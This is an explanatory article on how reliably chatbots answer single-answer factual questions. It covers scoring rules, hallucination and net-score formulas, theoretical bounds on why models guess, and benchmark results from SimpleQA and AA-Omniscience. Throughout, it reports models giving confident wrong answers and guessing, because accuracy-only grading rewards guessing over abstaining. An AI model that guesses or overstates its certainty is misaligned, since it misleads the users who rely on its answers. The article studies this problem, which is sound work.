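# How reliable chatbots are on factual questions with one correct answer, and why readers miss their errors

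## What counts as a single-answer question, and how answers are scored

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text. People use these chatbots to look things up, and some of their questions have exactly one correct answer, such as a date or a name. Chatbots get some of these questions wrong, and the wrong answers read much like the right ones.

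One single-answer question is when Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, gave the year as 1987, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening a day later. The wrong year is an embedded error, meaning a false claim within an otherwise correct answer.

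Researchers use "hallucination" for any false statement that a model presents as fact, whether it appears alone or among true ones, and "overreliance" for accepting a wrong AI answer. Smooth prose may encourage overreliance, because processing fluency, or how easily a reader takes in a text, can affect whether the text seems true.

### Questions with one answer

A single-answer question is a factual question with one correct answer that anyone can check against a source. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set out rules for SimpleQA, their test of short factual questions. The wording must allow only one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the writer must ask "which city" or "which company". The answer also must not change over time. A question about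 Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to specify a season, such as season 13, because her partner may change between seasons. Finally, two people working separately must reach the same answer and find web pages that support it.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge, gives another example of narrowing a question, this time in law. Its automated question writer first produced a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have, a revision step narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020.

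Some questions are still ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found that two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and that John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. A test may therefore mark a model wrong because the question is ambiguous.

Questions of judgement, advice or summary have no reference answer. No source settles which Marley album is the best, or whether a family with small children would enjoy the museum, and two good summaries of the same book may have almost no sentences in common. Graders instead use a rubric, which lists what a good reply should contain. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, works this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, notes that a longer reply has more chances to satisfy the rubric.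 OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, a correction that single-answer questions don't need.

### Answering from memory and answering after a search

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a piece of text that may be shorter than a word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of "DEEPSEEK" split into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model computes the probability of each possible next token, and one is added to the text. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of writing. According to OpenAI's blog post on the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that writing has no labels marking statements as true or false. The same procedure can therefore produce "1986"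 or "1987" as the year a museum opened, and no step checks a record of opening dates.

A closed-book answer comes from the model's training alone. With web search, software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model predicts its answer. Google says that AI Overviews, which search first, are more accurate than its Gemini model alone.

Searching the web can introduce other errors. The Marley answer linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit, but it didn't mention the opening date. Another was a travel blog with inexact information, and the third was a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The Star describes another case in which the search found the right page but the answer was still wrong. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system linked to the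 organisation's website, which lists him as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

An answer is ungrounded if its linked sources do not fully support it, whether or not it is true. A reader who gets a true but ungrounded answer cannot confirm it from the links. A chatbot may also write a new answer each time, so asking the same question twice within seconds can produce one right answer and one wrong one. A single try is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a chatbot is.

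### Four grades

A grader compares each reply with the reference answer. The grader is usually another language model, since a person would take too long to read thousands of replies. Jackson and colleagues use four grades and illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

- "24.8" is correct.
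- "25" is partly correct: accurate, but short of the detail the question asked for.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source is an abstention, a reply that gives no answer.

Hedged replies cause most of the difficulty in scoring. SimpleQA, which has no grade for partly correct answers, asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, however unsure it sounds. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader are more lenient in a similar case, a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply says it doesn't know, then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as an abstention rather than an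 incorrect answer. The same instructions are strict about software versions. They grade "1.5" as incorrect if the reference answer is "1.5.0", even though the note beside the example describes the reply as correct but incomplete.

Graders do seem to apply such rules consistently. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with the grading model on two.

### From grades to scores

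Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partly correct, *i* the incorrect and *a* the abstentions, and let *N* be the total number of questions. Four scores follow:

- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- wrong-answer rate = *i* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The formulas for accuracy, hallucination rate and net score come from Jackson and colleagues, who call the net score the Omniscience Index. The index runs from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

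Now suppose that two invented models each answer 100 questions, with no partly correct replies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 55 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 5 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 25% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | 25/30 = 83% | 5/45 = 11% |
| Net score | 45 | 50 |

Model A is clearly more accurate, but Model B has a far lower hallucination rate and a slightly higher net score. Which is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, A scores 70 − 25*k* and B scores 55 − 5*k*, so they tie at *k* = 0.75. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good.

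Accuracy uses a *k* of 0, and the net score uses a *k* of 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, sets *k* at 4, which would give A −30 points and B 35. The penalty also determines when answering is better than abstaining. An answer with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when *q* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50% under the net score and 80% when *k* is 4.

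A weakness of the net score is that a model can get 0 by abstaining from every question. Jackson and colleagues note that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

The hallucination rate is easier to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model with 98 correct answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 2% of its answers are false.

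Other publications use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. OpenAI's blog post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The post calls the 26% and 75% hallucination rates, but they are wrong-answer rates in the terms above. Jackson and colleagues' formula gives 33% and 99% for the same results. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also counts hallucinations as a share of all replies. Two of the models it tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both score 38.8%, but Llama hallucinates in 30% of cases and Gemma in almost 59%, because Llama abstains more.

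*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) goes further by counting correct abstentions toward accuracy. One of its tests has 100 questions, and the model should abstain on all of them, so it could score 100% without stating any facts.

### Confidence

To abstain well, a model needs some signal of which answers are doubtful. Researchers can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or, as Wei and colleagues also did, ask it the same question 100 times and count how often it gives its most common answer.

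Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, which *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

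A model can be well calibrated and have a low AUC, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help a user find the three wrong answers. A second chatbot also gets seven right, but states 99% confidence on those and 95% on the three it gets wrong. It is badly overconfident, but its AUC is 1, and a user who knew the pattern could discard every answer below 97% and keep only the correct ones.

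Discrimination matters more for deciding when to abstain, and a model with middling discrimination must withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71, in line with the average in published work. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of its correct ones. Model B in the table looks like model A with its doubtful answers withheld, but with a loss of only 15 of A's 70 correct answers. Getting from A to B this way would take better discrimination than the simulated model has.

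Both measures also apply to people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) computes them for users' confidence in a model's answers.

### Errors per question, per claim and per answer

Everything so far assumes a short reply with one thing to grade. But chatbots often write paragraphs containing many claims (statements that can each be checked), and even one sentence can contain several. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave a title, a year (2002) and a university (Carnegie Mellon). They marked the title and year as wrong and did not object to the university.

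Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and makes ten claims in each reply. Four of the hundred claims are false, spread across three replies, and only one of the four is about what the user asked. The error rate is 10% per question, because the chatbot got one of the ten questions wrong. It is 4% per claim, and 30% per answer if any false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure errors per question, while *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures them per claim. It splits machine-written biographies into "atomic facts" of one piece of information each and checks every fact against Wikipedia. It scores facts rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. One sample text scores 66.7% by claim, but 0 under older methods that required every fact to be supported. But the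 score weighs all facts equally, so a model can raise it by adding easy true statements to a biography without correcting a wrong date.

How much a new model appears to improve can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often an answer contains any error, and warns that error rates on such user-reported conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

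Error rates published side by side may not count the same errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of the claims made by its o3 model were incorrect, and that 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the later gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. An answer that put the opening of Marley's museum a year late would contain an incorrect claim, but it might well not count as a major one.

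## Mathematical arguments for why models give wrong answers

A model may give a wrong date because its training text contained that date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make such errors even if every sentence they learned from were true. They argue that pretraining produces a model that must state some falsehoods, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over abstention. The same four authors published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions build on an earlier proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

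The proofs about pretraining concern base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider facts that can't be inferred from any rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well has to give such sentences some probability, because people write them. If it generates one about a lunch that wasn't in its training data, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

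How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text missed. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 10 of them belong to species logged only once, the next bird has about a one in ten chance of belonging to a new species.

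A calibrated model gives the missing facts, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. (Calibration here concerns how often the model writes a statement, not the confidence it reports.) But the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

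hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The proof assumes an unchanging world, error-free documents with at most one fact each, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. The model also writes without a prompt, so nobody has asked it anything.

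The term with 300 in it is negligible for lunches, because an astronomical number of possible lunches were never eaten. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so for birthdays the term comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is useless unless more than 82% of birthday mentions are one-offs. The later papers fix this and also cover questions and abstentions.

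### Judging an answer and writing one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at writing valid statements.

All plausible statements fall into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text contains only valid statements. The judging test draws half its statements from the training distribution and half at random from *E*. A language model can be used for this test without further training. A statement is classified as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise.

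The model can fail the test in two ways, and each kind of failure implies errors in its writing.

- It may rate a false statement above the threshold. Any given false statement has a 1/(2|*E*|) chance of coming up in the test, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as high.
- It may rate true statements below the threshold. Suppose these make up 10% of the training text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own output below the threshold. True statements can take up little of that 10%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are only |*V*| of them. The rest is false.

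Adding the two cases gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements. Each statement gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model classifies them all as invalid. It is therefore wrong about every true statement, and true statements make up half the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

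The bound would be meaningless if δ were large, but pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss (the quantity that pretraining minimizes) when one scales the probabilities of all above-threshold statements up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, training can still lower the loss through a simple rescaling. The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time.

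### The singleton rate

The general bound needs a misjudgement rate, which nobody can look up. For arbitrary facts, though, Kalai and colleagues replace it with something countable. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it; examples that only say "I don't know" don't count. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

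error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close the bound comes to 20% depends on *N*. With perfect calibration and a billion training examples, the formula gives 18.9%. With a million it gives 7.7%, and with ten thousand it gives a negative number, which is no information at all.

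The proof also includes an example of a model that memorizes every answer in its training data and otherwise guesses at random, abstaining as often as the training text does. This model is calibrated, and with a billion examples its error rate is at most about 20%, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate from the same assumptions.

The memorizing model gets every singleton right, so the result doesn't mean that models fail on facts they have seen once. The model errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data, and the singletons are only used to estimate how often such people come up.

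The same example shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A base model learns to abstain about as often as the people who wrote the text did, and the questions they couldn't answer have little to do with the ones the model can't answer reliably.

The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors, partly because real training text contains falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala were less sure about their own simplifications. They concede that models might hallucinate less because real documents contain many facts each, in which case their bound wouldn't apply.

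*Innovation* (2026), a theory paper on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework also has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as anything the source of the documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia is said to hallucinate whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The newer proof largely resolves this by sorting statements into valid and erroneous, so a true statement missing from the training text can count as valid.

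Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) with n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of once-only facts went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A 50% rate is consistent with the bound even at a once-only share of 100%, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with that share. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. These results fit the theory well, but the models were far simpler than any chatbot.

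### Errors on well-documented facts

If a type of fact usually appears many times in the training data, the singleton rate is near zero and the bound gives little reason to expect errors. This seems to fit capital cities, which models rarely get wrong, but not books and articles. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though authors, publishers and libraries list the same titles repeatedly.

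Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound of zero on the error rate doesn't rule out errors, and they suggest a different cause. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, and a model that represents something poorly will make errors about it however often it appears in the training text. They illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence, so it has to guess between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong at least half the time, even with more training text.

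The validity bound holds for any cause of misjudgement, so it covers errors of this sort. It implies that a calibrated model that misjudges references will also invent them, but it does not explain why a large modern model would misjudge them.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) looks for errors that models make even when they can correctly answer questions about the relevant fact. The researchers paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fit both, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. The model being tested had to name the scientist who matched. Separately, the researchers asked it two questions about that fact, one for each scientist. They used 2,925 such items to test eight setups, which covered four model families with more or less reasoning before the answer. None of the setups could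 search the web.

The models chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of items, depending on the setup, often despite knowing both relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its low-reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Across the eight setups, that share ranged from 36% to 80%, while errors where the model got both facts wrong never exceeded 5.5% of the total. When the researchers put the two profiles into the prompt, six of the eight setups made no errors.

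Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which two lines of inference compete, and an association that was frequent in pretraining can override the one needed to answer the question. Asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein did *not* formulate special relativity, a language model might still pick Einstein, because relativity and Einstein occur together so often. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific links between a person and, say, an award or an institution, rather than from a preference for famous names. In every setup, errors were rarer when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

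That explanation is much less secure than the error counts. Its main theorem assumes that the wording of the question doesn't shift the model's preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A looser version allows the wording a limited effect. The paper also couldn't confirm that the tempting associations were more frequent, because the training text was unavailable. Still, the counts show that the singleton rate leaves out a real source of errors. A model may wrongly answer a question that depends on a fact even when that fact is in its training data and the model can state it.

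### Why guessing survives later training

None of these lower bounds necessarily holds for a finished chatbot, because later training changes the probabilities that pretraining had calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues also don't think hallucinations are inevitable, although some others have argued that they are. A program that answered questions from a fixed list, did arithmetic with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

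Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *q* of being right therefore earns *q* points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

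"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose penalizing errors and telling the model the penalty. As noted earlier, a penalty of *k* makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *k*/(*k* + 1), so a threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). The table gives the average score of an answer at three levels of confidence.

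| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should thus answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

### Does grading really cause the guessing?

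The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows that a model built to maximize accuracy would guess, not that benchmarks influence how models are trained. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training also encourages guessing more directly, because much of the later training rewards replies that human raters would like, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

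In a talk presenting the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Four models answered each question as usual, and then again with a safeguard in which the model writes two independent answers and abstains if it finds that they disagree.

| | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, with safeguard | Net score, usual | Net score, with safeguard |
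|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they looked at the net score. This supports the claim that judging models by accuracy discourages a useful fix, but it doesn't show that any developer has rejected one for this reason. OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that companies can resist the incentive, since the model abstained far more than o4-mini and so scored slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy.

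The experiment also shows that when models are told they may abstain, they respond to the stakes, but not enough. Stating a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and would have done better by never answering. In another test, Jackson and colleagues told models that abstaining was better than being wrong, and all but one of the 36 still attempted at least 65% of the questions. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked six smaller models about terms that don't exist. The models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether a term existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant.

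Web search doesn't remove the incentive either. Whenever a search turns up nothing conclusive, a model graded on accuracy still gains by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the remedy. Real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could learn to abstain perfectly under stated penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. They accept that tests without stated penalties are closer to real use and could also measure whether a model works out for itself how serious an error would be, which their experiment doesn't measure.

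### What a lower bound can tell a user

A lower bound applies to the average error rate over a type of question, so the error rate one person sees can be much lower or higher. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions spread across 40 celebrities and one mention each for 200 other people. The singleton rate is 20%, but someone who asks a base model only about the celebrities may never see an error, while someone who asks about people the text never mentions will get a wrong date nearly every time the model gives one.

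Most kinds of fact also have no published singleton rate, and Kalai and Vempala note that their measure of calibration takes too much computation for many models. As a rule of thumb, the theory gives most reason to doubt details that few people would ever have written down, such as a private person's date of death or a figure from the minutes of a town meeting. Widely recorded details can still be wrong, because a low minimum error rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the invented references show. Measurement is needed to find which answers in a list of ten are wrong, or to put an upper limit on how many are, because none of these bounds can do either.

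## Tests of what models know without looking anything up

Closed-book tests measure error rates directly, using 1,000 to 6,000 single-answer questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA became the standard test after its release in 2024, and Google later published a corrected version. For current models, the most useful results come from AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis keeps up to date.

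### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues had people write questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), or on what date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold in the United States (23 October 2018). Each writer saw four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one reply was wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer. The question stayed in only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. This produced 4,326 questions, all answerable by the end of 2023. About a third of the answers are dates, a quarter are people and 15% are numbers.

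As a check, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the grading model marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grading model had made a mistake on 15, and the third person had made mistakes on another 13, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 were marked wrong because of faults in the questions or the answer key, so about 3% of the test is wrong, and a perfect model would score about 97%.

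The first results, from 2024, are now history. The net scores in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 29.3 | −13.4 |
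| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

All of these models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The smaller models got very few questions right. GPT-4o mini answered almost every question and was nearly always wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer three quarters of the questions.

The F-score was OpenAI's headline figure. It is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. In the notation used earlier, it works out as

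F = 2*c* / (*N* + *c* + *i*)

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score, despite giving 61 wrong answers per 100 questions to Sonnet's 36, because the F-score can reward guessing. One more guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 38% gains from any guess that is more than 19% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a penalty for wrong answers instead. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts Sonnet well ahead.

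### Repairing the answer key

Besides wrong answers, SimpleQA had groups of very similar questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which is 2.7% of the test. Another seven asked in which episode of *South Park* something happened. The Google team suspected that the question writers had poor incentives, since writing many similar questions from one source is quick. They cut the test to 1,000 questions and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score at each step.

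| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Drop shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

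Removing duplicates hardly affected the score, but correcting the answer key raised it by 4.4 points with no change to the model. The last step deliberately removed most of that gain to leave future models room to improve.

The repair also suggests that hard tests contain a larger share of bad questions. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because of ambiguous or conflicting sources, whereas OpenAI had estimated that 3% of the full set was faulty. The share was probably higher because the earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models had all missed. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so choosing questions this way picks up faulty ones along with hard ones.

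The new key also accepts ranges for numbers, so that close answers are not marked wrong. The original key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, so a reply of 8,333 counted as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Counts up to 50 must still be exact, but larger quantities get a margin of about 1%, or 5% for very large ones.

On the finished test in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.3% right, so it gave a wrong answer to almost 44%. GPT-5 had a similar wrong-answer rate. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 19.2% of all questions right, for a wrong-answer rate of 16%. Opus 4 made fewer errors because it answered fewer questions. When it did answer, it was right 54% of the time, against 56% for Gemini, so users had no more reason to believe its answers.

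Google used the errors of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select questions, which may have biased the test slightly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and those of two newer Claude models were 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was half a point higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, though, so its first place doesn't depend on the selection.

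The research group Epoch AI also runs the test, and it changed its method in August 2026 because scores depended heavily on a model's willingness to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch now tells each model "This is a guessing game, not a test" and adds that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its older scores. The new scores are a good way to compare what models know when pushed to answer, but they don't measure how often a model would mislead someone who hadn't asked it to guess.

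The test is only useful for measuring memory. With search switched on, models score almost perfectly.

### AA-Omniscience and the instruction to abstain

Jackson and colleagues, at Artificial Analysis, wanted questions that professionals might need answered. They set up a program based on GPT-5 that wrote questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and then dropped or revised those that were ambiguous, repetitive or too easy. The result was 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case that the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. (It was Faulkner County.)

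The model gets the topic, a request to answer without explanation, and a reminder that abstaining is better than being wrong. That reminder is nearly the opposite of Epoch's note. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than did those of the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. Each model took the test once, but ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical net scores.

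When the test launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were very different. The last two columns of this table and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published scores. A definite answer is one that the grader marked correct or incorrect.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Definite answers that were correct |
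|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 42% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at only 4.8, and just two other models scored above zero. All four had instructions to admit ignorance, but 46% of Opus's assertions were still wrong, as were about half or more of the other three models' assertions.

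Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable ones because of its low hallucination rate. But its definite answers were the least likely to be correct, because its knowledge was so limited. A reader who sees a definite answer needs to know how often such answers are right, which depends on the model's knowledge as well as its caution.

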